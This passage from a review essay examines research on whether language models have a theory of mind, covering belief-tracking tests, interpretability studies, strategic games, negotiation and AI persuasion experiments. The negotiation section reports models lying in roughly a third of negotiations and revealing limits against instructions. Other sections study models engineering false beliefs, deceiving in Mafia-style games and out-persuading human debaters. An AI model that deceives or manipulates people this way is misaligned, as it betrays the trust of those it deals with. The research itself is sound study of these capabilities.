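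Most claims that models have a theory of mind are based on answers that match people's. Those who disagree mostly cite altered stories meant to show that the models compute their answers differently. The answers can match even if the computation differs. GPT-3.5 got most of Kosinski's original stories right, but probably not by tracking what the characters believed.

Hu and colleagues warn that later successes can be misleading too. When someone publishes a story that fools a model, the developer can train the next version on it, which amounts to adding another memorized answer. They therefore recommend testing open models that nobody updates between tests.

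Wrong answers can also be poor evidence of whether a model understands other minds. In one altered story, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly," its label says video. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should believe him. But the word "confusingly" leads readers to expect that somebody will be confused, and a model that picks up this hint will get the answer wrong. Ullman, whose own altered stories started much of the dispute, is one of the three researchers who make this point.

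Some researchers would rather compare how models and people reach their answers than compare the answers themselves. One proposal from cognitive science is that people assume others act to get what they want with as little effort as possible, given what they believe, and then reason backwards from an action to the beliefs and desires behind it.

### Testing GPT-4o for a theory

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, looked for a computation of this kind. They take the word "theory" literally and require it to have three properties, though it doesn't have to be the theory people use. It must be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict what someone will do. It must be abstract, applying the same principles in situations that look different. And it must be consistent, so that the actions it predicts from mental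 states agree with the mental states it infers from actions.

In their simple task, a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to say which container he would open. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket".

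Jason should cross the room only if he dislikes one fruit, thinks the box holds only that fruit, and thinks the basket holds some of the fruit he likes. This happens in 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 15 percent, of the combinations, so a program that always answered "box" would be right 85 percent of the time. GPT-4o did something more sophisticated, since its answers agreed better with rules that combine beliefs, desires and distance than with rules that leave any of these out. Muchovej and colleagues therefore accept that GPT-4o may be coherent.

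Another version of the task is set at a film festival. The character can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Waiting replaces walking, and genres replace fruit. Every combination in the fruit task has a counterpart here, so anyone who applies the same theory to both should give matching answers.

GPT-4o's answers still matched the full set of rules best, but less closely than before, and the second-best match was now a set that leaves out beliefs. Its predictions in the two tasks correlated at only 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. When GPT-4o worked backwards from the character's actions, its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the two tasks (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly matched (0.18).

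The two tasks are not quite equivalent, however. Jason can open a box of apples and oranges and take only an apple, but someone who hates romance can't watch only the action half of an action romance. That person might sensibly wait for the later film, while Jason would open the box. Some of the mismatch could therefore reflect good judgement, though this would not explain why inferences about desires fared so much worse than inferences about beliefs.

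The last test was for consistency within each task. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, and a model gives a 0.9 probability that he goes to the basket if he dislikes apples, 0.1 if he likes both fruits, and 0 if he dislikes oranges. Now Jason goes to the basket. By Bayes' rule,

P(desire | action) ∝ P(action | desire) × P(desire)

If the three desires were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Jason dislikes apples is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0), or 90 percent. A model with a consistent theory should give roughly that probability when asked directly what he likes.

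GPT-4o's direct answers did not match the ones calculated from its own predictions. Muchovej and colleagues also ran a more lenient check of whether the mental state GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it was explaining. Agreement was again below the near-perfect level they expected. They conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but the lenient check does not support a claim that strong, because it found some agreement.

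### Newer models

Muchovej and colleagues ran their tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, an old model that answered without reasoning first. They expected other models to perform similarly, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. It had 28 models play a text game in which people enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. The player has to decide whether a teammate needs to be told what is in one of the containers. When models had to choose without first writing out their reasoning, those released before GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent did about as well as the ten human volunteers.

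Ackerman then made the stories longer in two ways. Adding events that changed what somebody knew lowered the scores of the successful models, but adding events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect. This would be expected if the models keep a record of who knows what, because only the first kind of event requires an update.

Sometimes the player was the one who had left the room and missed a change, so the right move was to ask the teammate. No model, not even these, did notably better than chance at this without writing out its reasoning. A fully abstract theory would cover the player too, since the rule that people don't know what happened in their absence applies to everyone.

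### How researchers look inside

A model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers adjust in turn. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Anyone with a copy of the model can record or change these numbers. Companies don't release copies of systems such as GPT-6 or Claude, so the published studies use smaller or older open models.

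The simplest way to read activations is with a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact from them. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave false-belief stories to two models with about 7 billion parameters. Their probes could predict from the attention heads whether a statement was true according to the character, and whether it was true according to an all-knowing reader. The all-knowing reader's view was easier to predict. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar signals in a model given video of a simple grid world.

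A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. To test this, researchers alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. When Zhu and colleagues shifted activations in the direction their probe had found, the models' scores on belief questions changed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), scores also changed on kinds of questions the probe had not been trained on. The survey also reports that representations of a character's belief shift with irrelevant changes in wording, while those of the all-knowing view are fairly stable. The models' internal representations of belief thus seem to be fragile, as their answers are.

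A more precise intervention is to copy activations from one run of a model into another. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives an example. A model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and answers "blue" when asked what she thinks. When the researchers replace only one small part of its activations with the matching part from a run in which the colour was red, the answer changes to "red".

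The swap proves that this part of the activations can control the answer in stories like this one, but other parts may also contribute, and this part may not matter in other stories. Researchers use training to find the part that controls the answer best, and Steele and colleagues acknowledge that this search can find a part that changes the answer when swapped but that the model doesn't normally rely on. They guard against this by comparing the part with randomly chosen ones and by checking that removing it disrupts ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues add that researchers still have to decide what would count as a belief or a desire before they can find one in the activations.

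### Belief tracking as retrieval

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what models do with beliefs. Its stories each have two characters and two containers. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers in roughly these steps:

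1. As it reads, it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to look back and find "second drink".
4. It then looks back again to find which word that was, and answers "coffee".

The best evidence for separate steps comes from copying activations from one story into another. In the source story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of that run into the run on the story about Bob and Carla, where the drinks are beer and coffee. When they copied from late layers, the model answered "tea", so it had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied from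 middle layers, it answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The copied activations must have encoded something like "the first drink", which is beer in the story about Bob and Carla. Simply memorising an answer would not explain this result.

The model does another lookup when the story says that one character can observe the other, and uses that sentence to connect the observer to what the other character did. The researchers took activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla and swapped them into one in which he can't, which changed the model's answer about his belief from "unknown" to the drink.

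They found the same pattern in Meta's Llama-3-70B, a larger Llama model and Qwen2.5-14B. This is good evidence that the models solve these stories systematically. But the stories include explicit statements of who can see whom, so the models don't have to make the inference that GPT-4 had failed to make about transparent containers. The questions also cover only what someone believes, so they don't test how a model combines beliefs with desires.

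### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Steele and colleagues found that models store the colour Anna has in mind in a place that is not reserved for beliefs. Changing the stored colour changed answers about the real cup almost as strongly as it changed answers about what Anna thinks. A separate part of the activations, located at the question, determines whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with the real colour.

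*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested whether any of this machinery is specific to reasoning about minds. Like Zaitchik's Polaroid experiment, it compared beliefs with photographs. In the belief version, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves. Then its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves.

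They also added a version in the programming language Python that has no story. If `a` is a list, the line `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy, which keeps its old contents when `a` changes. The line `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. After `a` changes, the copy is out of date, like Alice's belief and the photograph.

Sahin and colleagues swapped the output of every attention head in Qwen2.5-14B between matched examples. One group of heads registered whether the belief, picture or copy was out of date, and a later group retrieved the answer. The pattern of heads that registered the out-of-date information was similar in all three versions, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. An adjustment derived from the photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one derived from the belief stories, and an adjustment from Python had three-quarters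 of the effect. But the sharing was only partial, since adjustments from the belief stories had just over a third of the full effect on Python questions.

In people, by contrast, brain imaging shows that a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that they missed parts of Qwen that are specific to beliefs. They tested only first-order beliefs in three kinds of story.

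### Three explanations of the success

One explanation is that training on text produces a model of minds, in line with Kosinski's suggestion about learning language. *Mechanist* (2026) gives some support to the idea that prediction is enough. It reports attention heads that are necessary for the Pythia models to answer questions about beliefs, and finds that these heads form during training on text at about the same time as the ability. The record-keeping in Ackerman's game also fits this explanation, as does GPT-4o's fairly steady inference of beliefs from actions. GPT-4o's erratic treatment of desires does not fit, because a model of minds needs to cover both beliefs and desires.

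Models may instead learn many narrow regularities that happen to give the right answers. Hu and colleagues point out that if Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely from the fact that forks are usually in kitchens.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested how much such regularities might explain. They gave 41 open models 192 short passages in which a character either sees or misses an object being moved. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to the difference, and the best was right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent for people. Both models and people were more likely to name the object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" when somebody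 is mistaken, so a model could learn this from word patterns alone. The wording affected people about as much as it affected a typical model, but what John had seen affected people more than it affected any model. Such regularities probably contribute to models' answers, but they can't easily explain why swapping activations made a model answer "beer", or why an adjustment taken from Python code changes its answers about Alice.

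The remaining explanation is that models apply general reasoning to people. Keeping track of outdated information is useful for photographs, computer programs and many other things, and a false belief is another example of outdated information. Sahin and colleagues' results favour this explanation most directly. The large gains from letting models reason at length also favour it, as de Haan and colleagues argue.

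These explanations can all be partly true of the same model. For simple stories about who saw what, the best-supported explanation is that models have a general ability to track outdated information, though word patterns also influence their answers. It is much less clear whether any model has a unified theory of how beliefs and desires together cause behaviour. The main evidence against this comes from one 2024 model, and studies of activations have focused on beliefs.

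### The reply that people use shortcuts too

It may be unfair to require a model to use a theory of other minds if people often don't use one. Hu and colleagues note that people sometimes multiply from memory, and that psychologists disagree about how people read minds. People may imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or respond directly to visible cues, instead of reasoning from a theory. People also failed on half of Ullman's alterations, and they share the quirk about "thinks" with models.

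Some of the models' weaknesses resemble those of human memory. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested six models on conversations in which someone changes their mind. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it needs a day's notice. The models did well on questions about what the person believes now, but much worse on questions about what the person believed earlier. People also give too much weight to recent information, and it interferes with their older memories. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't test people on the same conversations, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

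The reply has some force against Muchovej and colleagues. They chose not to use people as the benchmark, so their results don't show how closely people's predictions about fruit would match those about films. If people's answers correlated at 0.6, GPT-4o's 0.48 would count much less against it.

Even so, a person's shortcuts and a model's can fail in different situations. People probably wouldn't make GPT-3.5's mistake about the cat that Mark had moved himself. Someone who relies on a model to predict people's behavior needs to know when its shortcuts fail, and experience with other people is a poor guide to that.

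## Games and tasks that require acting on others' beliefs

A model can correctly predict what someone will do and still fail to act on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) found this in a very simple game, and introduced the terms literal and functional theory of mind to describe it. They argue in *Position* that most tests of language models measure only whether a model can predict behaviour, not whether it responds sensibly. Researchers can usually assume that a person who can do the first will also do the second. For example, someone who knows that a friend is allergic to nuts will not normally bake them a nut cake.

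### Playing against someone who always picks Rock

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against constant Rock, a sensible player soon switches to Paper and stays there. The researchers measured how far a model fell short of that with its average regret:

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

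Here r*ₜ is what the best possible player would have earned in round t, rₜ is what the model earned, and T is the number of rounds. A player who picks all three moves equally often earns nothing on average and has a regret of 1.

Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97 percent of the time, but its regret was 0.97, so it was playing almost at random. Acting on its own predictions would have cut the regret to 0.05. Mixtral, another open model, predicted equally well and had a regret of 0.54. A simple program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.08.

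Mixing the three moves evenly is the textbook strategy for this game, because no opponent can exploit it. But it gives up nearly all the available points against an opponent who never changes.

The high prediction scores are less impressive than they look because the models got them by continuing a written record of the game, and after a long run of "Rock" the most likely next word is "Rock". When Mixtral had to answer a question about the next move instead, its accuracy fell to 60 percent. When it reasoned before answering, its accuracy fell to 34 percent, about the same as guessing. Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference between continuing a text and making a decision.

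But bad predictions can't explain all of the poor play. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B what the opponent was about to do, the model's regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the table-keeping program.

A reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly against the constant opponents, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted only 64 percent of their moves. It played badly when the opponent's moves depended on its own previous ones, with a regret of 0.91. Evidently, at least among open models of that period, a model could be good at either predicting or playing without being good at the other.

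### An employer who notices habits

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models against more capable opponents. It compared 2,099 model agents with 251 people in two games.

In the inspection game, the participant plays an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. Working is the better choice only if an inspection is likely. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and allowed for how its own earlier choices would affect what the employee expected, so an employee with predictable habits did badly. The 67 participants each played 150 rounds and believed that the employer was a real person.

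Some models played two versions, and in one they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table shows average earnings per round, in points for people and cents for models.

| Player | Asked only to choose | Asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

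GPT-5 matched people without any help. GPT-4.1 matched them only when told to predict first, and DeepSeek and Gemini still did worse than people even with that instruction. Without it, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in at least 95 percent of rounds, so an employer that tracked their choices could easily catch them. People and GPT-5 both worked in about a third of rounds.

Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than a coin toss and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned much more when they had to make predictions. Having to make a new guess each round probably just stopped them from shirking all the time. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more.

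Sohail and colleagues then looked for the formula that best described each group's choices. The most sophisticated candidate, called influence play, updates the employee's estimate p of the chance that the employer will not inspect:

new p = p + η(a − p) + κ(b − q)

The number a is 1 if the employer has just skipped an inspection and 0 otherwise, so the middle term is ordinary learning from the employer's behaviour, at a speed set by η. The last term covers the employee's effect on the employer. The number b is 1 if the employee has just worked and 0 otherwise, and q is how likely the employer seemed to think the employee was to work. An employee who works when the employer thought it unlikely can expect fewer inspections afterwards. If κ is zero, the employee ignores this effect.

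Influence play best described how people and GPT-5 played, and also how GPT-4.1 and Gemini played when they had to predict first. Simulated players using the formula behaved much like the real people. They matched GPT-5 less closely, switching in 43 percent of rounds compared with GPT-5's 53 percent. So GPT-5 may well take its influence on the employer into account, but the formula does not capture everything GPT-5 does.

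### Opponents of depth 0, 1 and 2

The other game in the study was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that differed in how many steps of reasoning they applied:

- A depth-0 program tends to repeat its own most frequent move. If it has mostly played rock, the player should choose paper.
- A depth-1 program treats the player as someone who repeats moves, and tries to beat the player's favourite. If the player has mostly chosen rock, the program plays paper, so the player should switch to scissors.
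- A depth-2 program treats the player as someone who is trying to beat the program's own favourite. If it has mostly played rock, it prepares for paper by playing scissors, so the player should choose rock.

To win consistently, a player has to work out which program they are facing and reason exactly one step beyond its strategy. Reasoning two steps beyond doesn't help, because the player then counters a move the program won't make.

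Participants played 40 rounds against a program of a given depth. GPT-5 scored higher than people at every depth. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse, DeepSeek did much worse, and GPT-5 did slightly better. Asking DeepSeek to predict first made its decline less steep but didn't raise its overall score. GPT-5 and DeepSeek were the only models tested in this game.

GPT-5's instructions listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. A person with a notepad and no time limit might have done considerably better. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving both sides the same record would have made the comparison stronger. They also estimated how often each player adapted to the right depth, and found no reliable link between this and the player's score in any group. GPT-5 clearly won more points under these conditions,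 but the evidence that it did so by understanding its opponents better is weaker.

### Arranging what other people see

These games reward a player for predicting an opponent. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model can give someone a particular belief by controlling what they see. It adapts ExploreToM, a story generator that tracks what each character believes.

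In an example from the instructions to human participants, the player must get Olivia into the cafeteria, believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The player can do this by bringing Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then moving the laptop to reception. The plan fails if Olivia sees the player move the laptop.

Other goals involved second-order beliefs, such as making one character wrong about what another believes. Each task combined up to three such goals, which the player had to achieve at once. Slater and colleagues set each of 120 combinations of goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks. In 440 of them, at least one character had to end up with a false belief.

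| Player | False-belief tasks, percent solved | True-belief tasks, percent solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 88 |
| People | 55 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 86 |

GPT-5 was the only model to beat people on the false-belief tasks. On the true-belief tasks it did about as well as they did.

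The two Haiku models, the oldest in the table, solved most true-belief tasks but almost no false-belief ones. A player can often give someone a true belief by keeping everyone in the room while things happen, without thinking much about who knows what, but creating a false belief requires deciding what to hide and from whom. The reason three newer models did worse than the Haikus on true beliefs is less clear. They may have overcomplicated simple tasks, much as o1-preview attributed false beliefs to characters who had none.

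Slater and colleagues call the difficulty of false-belief tasks a positive signal for alignment, since it suggests that models are better at informing others than at deceiving them. This is limited reassurance, because the gap was only eight points for GPT-5. The tasks also don't measure whether a model would choose to deceive anyone, because the instructions specified every belief it had to create.

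The human score comes from 40 online workers, who each attempted 15 tasks after passing two practice tasks that excluded anyone who could not use the interface. People did poorly in a pilot that gave them the same text as the models, so the researchers built a version with pictures in which participants could drag characters and objects between rooms. The comparison is fair in that people and models each had a suitable format, but paid workers doing an odd task for the first time are not the best human planners.

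Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what, which allows a direct comparison of literal and functional theory of mind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all the questions correctly for 355 of the 440 false-belief tasks but completed only 209 of the tasks themselves. GPT-5 answered all the questions correctly for 338 and completed 350, so it showed no such gap overall.

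GPT-5 carried out 82 percent of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73 percent of those whose questions it had answered incorrectly, so its answers about a scene barely helped predict whether it could arrange that scene.

The simulated characters went wherever the player sent them and never became suspicious. Real people might if they were repeatedly asked to leave the room, and a player would have to take that into account. The tasks also exclude conversation, unlike MindGames, a test in which models change beliefs by presenting facts.

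### Sharing a house and very few messages

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets 300 tasks for small teams of AI agents in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has some private information and can send very few messages. Half the tasks give agents private goals in addition to the shared one.

In one task, three agents have to put a picture frame on the right kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows which cabinet it is but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows where the frame is but can't enter that room. Agent 2 can fetch the frame but knows neither location. Agent 0 should have named the cabinet at once, but it spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. Agent 1 guessed and sent Agent 2 to the wrong cabinet. By the time Agent 0 gave the right number, Agent 2 had placed the frame and the task was nearly over.

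Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems of this sort. Agents kept useful facts to themselves, asked teammates to go into rooms those teammates couldn't enter, or used their last message on something unimportant. One agent twice tried to message a teammate it had no connection to, and never gave the crucial fact to the one it could reach.

Seven models attempted each task three times. On the harder half of the test, no model solved any task in all three attempts. After each attempt, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew, and the models averaged 45.0 percent on these questions.

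The gap between knowing and acting is large, but smaller than those two figures suggest, because the 0 percent for the hard tasks requires three successes in a row, while the 45 percent for the questions is an average over single attempts. On single attempts, the models solved about 5 percent of the hard tasks. If both the tasks and the questions required three successes out of three, the averages would be 0 percent for the tasks and 16 percent for the questions.

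The zero score is also partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. An AI agent wrote them using earlier tasks as examples, and for the hard half, 90 percent of those examples were tasks that current models had failed. A new task then entered the test only if a model failed it with the normal, divided information and passed when every agent knew everything. This procedure is good for finding weaknesses, and it ensures that the tasks are possible. But because the tasks were selected for failure, the score doesn't measure how often models fail at household teamwork in general.

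On the standard half, which relied slightly less on past failures, the strongest models did better on the tasks than on the belief questions. Gemini-Flash solved 42.5 percent of the tasks on single attempts but answered 27.5 percent of the belief questions correctly, and Gemini-Pro's results were similar. The belief questions also seem to have been easier in the hard half, where Gemini-Pro got 63.3 percent right, compared with 27.5 percent in the standard half. It is therefore difficult to tell how much of the gap between task and question scores comes from the models and how much from the way the researchers built the two halves.

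Juneja and colleagues report no human participants. They limited how deeply beliefs were nested on the grounds that deeper levels are difficult even for people, but they did not measure how well people do at the levels they kept. Three strangers who could send only a message or two each might also make mistakes, such as putting the picture frame on the wrong cabinet.

### Negotiating with people

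Negotiation can test models against human opponents who want something different. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students who were finishing negotiation courses at an American business school.

Each side's score was its share of the gains from a deal. Suppose a seller could get $400,000 for a house elsewhere, and a comparable house would cost the buyer $500,000. Any price in between benefits both, and the total gain is $100,000. At $440,000, the buyer gains $60,000, or 60 percent of the total. Neither side knows the other's limit, so a good negotiator has to infer it from offers and arguments.

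In 89 sessions, students sold a property to GPT-5. In another 55, students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with several terms, such as salary and location. Here both sides can gain by trading, for example if the candidate cares most about location and the recruiter about salary. The students had just had a lesson on this kind of bargaining. GPT-5 matched or exceeded the human standard in both settings.

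That counts against Frey and Osborne's expectation that machines would be poor at negotiating, at least for short typed negotiations with clear terms. The property result is less secure than the job result, because GPT-5 was always the buyer and the scenario might have favoured buyers. Roles were random in the job negotiation, but there GPT-5 had extra software that prompted it to track what the other side wanted and plan each round.

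Zhu and colleagues also measured how much of the possible joint gain pairs of negotiators achieved. In a similar job scenario, 23 pairs of students achieved 87 percent on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 pairs 80 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs 75 percent. With the extra software, Claude rose to 90 percent, GPT-5 hardly changed, and no model did significantly worse than the students. The software generally helped weaker models most.

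A high share doesn't show whether a negotiator lied to get it. From transcripts, the study estimated lie rates of about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models from xAI lied much less.

Small models have bargained much worse than GPT-5. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people haggling over a price settled near the midpoint of the possible range, at about $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, even when they were the seller. Some model sellers also revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.

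Different behaviour can also produce similar results. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models in the same trading game. The models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of fairness, yet the total gains could be much the same. A player who accepts nearly every offer may do well in a friendly market but badly against an opponent who notices this.

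Models can also help people negotiate with one another. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), groups of people traded with access to AI advisers or to AI agents that could act for them. Trades proposed with AI help produced more joint gain than trades people proposed unaided. When agents were available, even people who did not use one benefited, which suggests that the agents were finding good trades rather than exploiting unassisted players.

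### Games with hidden enemies

In the party game Avalon, two of six players are secretly Evil. Players choose groups to go on quests, and an Evil member can make a quest fail. The Good players have to use the votes, the quest results and what everyone says to work out whom to exclude.

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a puzzle in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*. Two of five players are Evil. Alice and Bob go on a quest that fails, and then Carol and Dave go on another that fails. Each pair must contain one of the two Evil players, so Eve, the fifth player, must be Good. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to work this out.

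The researchers therefore divided the work. A language model handled the conversation and judged whether the chat made a player look more or less suspicious. A separate program calculated the probability that each player was Evil, using patterns from over 100,000 recorded games. HopTrace (You et al.) divided the work in a similar way for stories about nested beliefs.

The combined system won 67 percent of its games in a study with novice human players, who rated its contributions above those of agents that relied on a reasoning model alone. This success is hard to credit to the language model, because the separate program did most of the inference. In games among AI agents, teams of full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 71 percent on average without such a program, nearly matching the 75 percent won by teams of the combined system. But DeepSeek-R1 generated more than ten times as much text, which makes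 it slow for live play.

The system played only on the Good side, so its record shows how well it detects deception but not how well it deceives. Deception is harder to compare across people and machines, because a liar's win rate depends on how gullible the other players are. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) proposes a common measure for Mafia, a similar game. A language model reads transcripts of games played by humans and by models, and tries to name the secret mafia members. Those who are harder to identify are counted as better deceivers.

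Most of these games also make players take turns, which may suit models better than people. *Time to Talk* (2025) instead puts a model in a live group chat with human Mafia players, where it must decide when to speak as well as what to write. A player who stays silent while others accuse them can look guilty whatever they write later.

### Why the results differ

GPT-5 beat people in one study, but in another, by Juneja and colleagues, no model reliably solved any hard task. The two studies used very different tasks. Better models in the first study can't explain the gap, because the second study included GPT-5.4, a later version, which solved only 17.5 percent of even the standard tasks on single attempts.

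| Study | Other players | What the player can see | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohail and colleagues | One program | All moves, after each round | Average score |
| Slater and colleagues | Characters who obey | Everything, since only the player moves things | All goals met in one attempt |
| Zhu and colleagues | One student | Own limits but not the other side's | Share of the gains |
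| Rahimirad and colleagues | Five players | Votes, results and chat, but not roles | Team wins |
| Juneja and colleagues | Mostly one or two teammates | Own rooms and a few messages | The same task solved three times out of three |

The number of players matters because each player may need a record of what every other player knows. That means two records for two players, six for three and twelve for four. With a single opponent, a model also never has to choose which player to tell. In the household tasks, the team's success often depended on that choice.

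Missing information makes this worse, but it isn't enough on its own to make models fail. GPT-5 negotiated well without knowing the students' limits. A negotiator, however, knows what is missing and can ask about it or test it with an offer. Agent 0 had to realise unprompted that Agent 1 did not know which cabinet to use and would guess. A belief question directs the model to a gap that it had to notice unaided during the task, which is one reason a model can fail the task and still answer the question afterwards.

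Requiring repeated success lowers scores. If a player solves each task with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of three successes in a row is p³. GPT-5's 80 percent on Slater and colleagues' false-belief tasks would become 51 percent, and the human score of 55 percent would become 17 percent. Gemini-Pro's 6.7 percent on the hard household tasks would become 0.03 percent, so even a model that sometimes succeeds would probably score zero. The average is more useful for judging a negotiator who makes many separate deals, but a household robot that has to pass on the same kind of message every day should be judged on repeated success.

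## Experiments in which AI tries to persuade people

Researchers who study persuasion usually ask people their opinion on an issue before and after they talk with a persuader. A control group answers the same questions but talks about something else in between.

### What a shift of twelve points means

Suppose 200 people rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that cities should ban private cars. A computer picks half of them at random to chat with a model that argues for the ban. The other half chat with a model about gardening. Both groups start with an average of 40. Afterwards the first group averages 54 and the gardening group 42, so the effect of the argument is

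(54 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 12 points

The researchers subtract the gardening group's two points because people's answers drift a little even when nobody argues with them.

An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that one person in five moved by 60 and the rest didn't move. The average also doesn't show how many people changed sides. Someone who goes from 60 to 72 agreed all along, while someone who goes from 45 to 57 has switched. Some studies instead report the share of people who switched, also in percentage points, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

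### Champion debaters against AI

The most demanding test of this kind is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, people rated one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a model. The six models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to use facts and evidence in their arguments.

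The researchers made the human side as strong as they could. They held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers tried to persuade strangers, and invited back roughly the top tenth. They hired fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

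| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted people's views by about 13 points, more than any human group did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

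A few gifted individuals could still have beaten AI without raising their group's average much. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and the highest was 9.9 points. Their method pulls unusual scores towards the group average, so it would tend to understate an exceptional persuader's effect. Without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

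### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and read what the AI would have written there.

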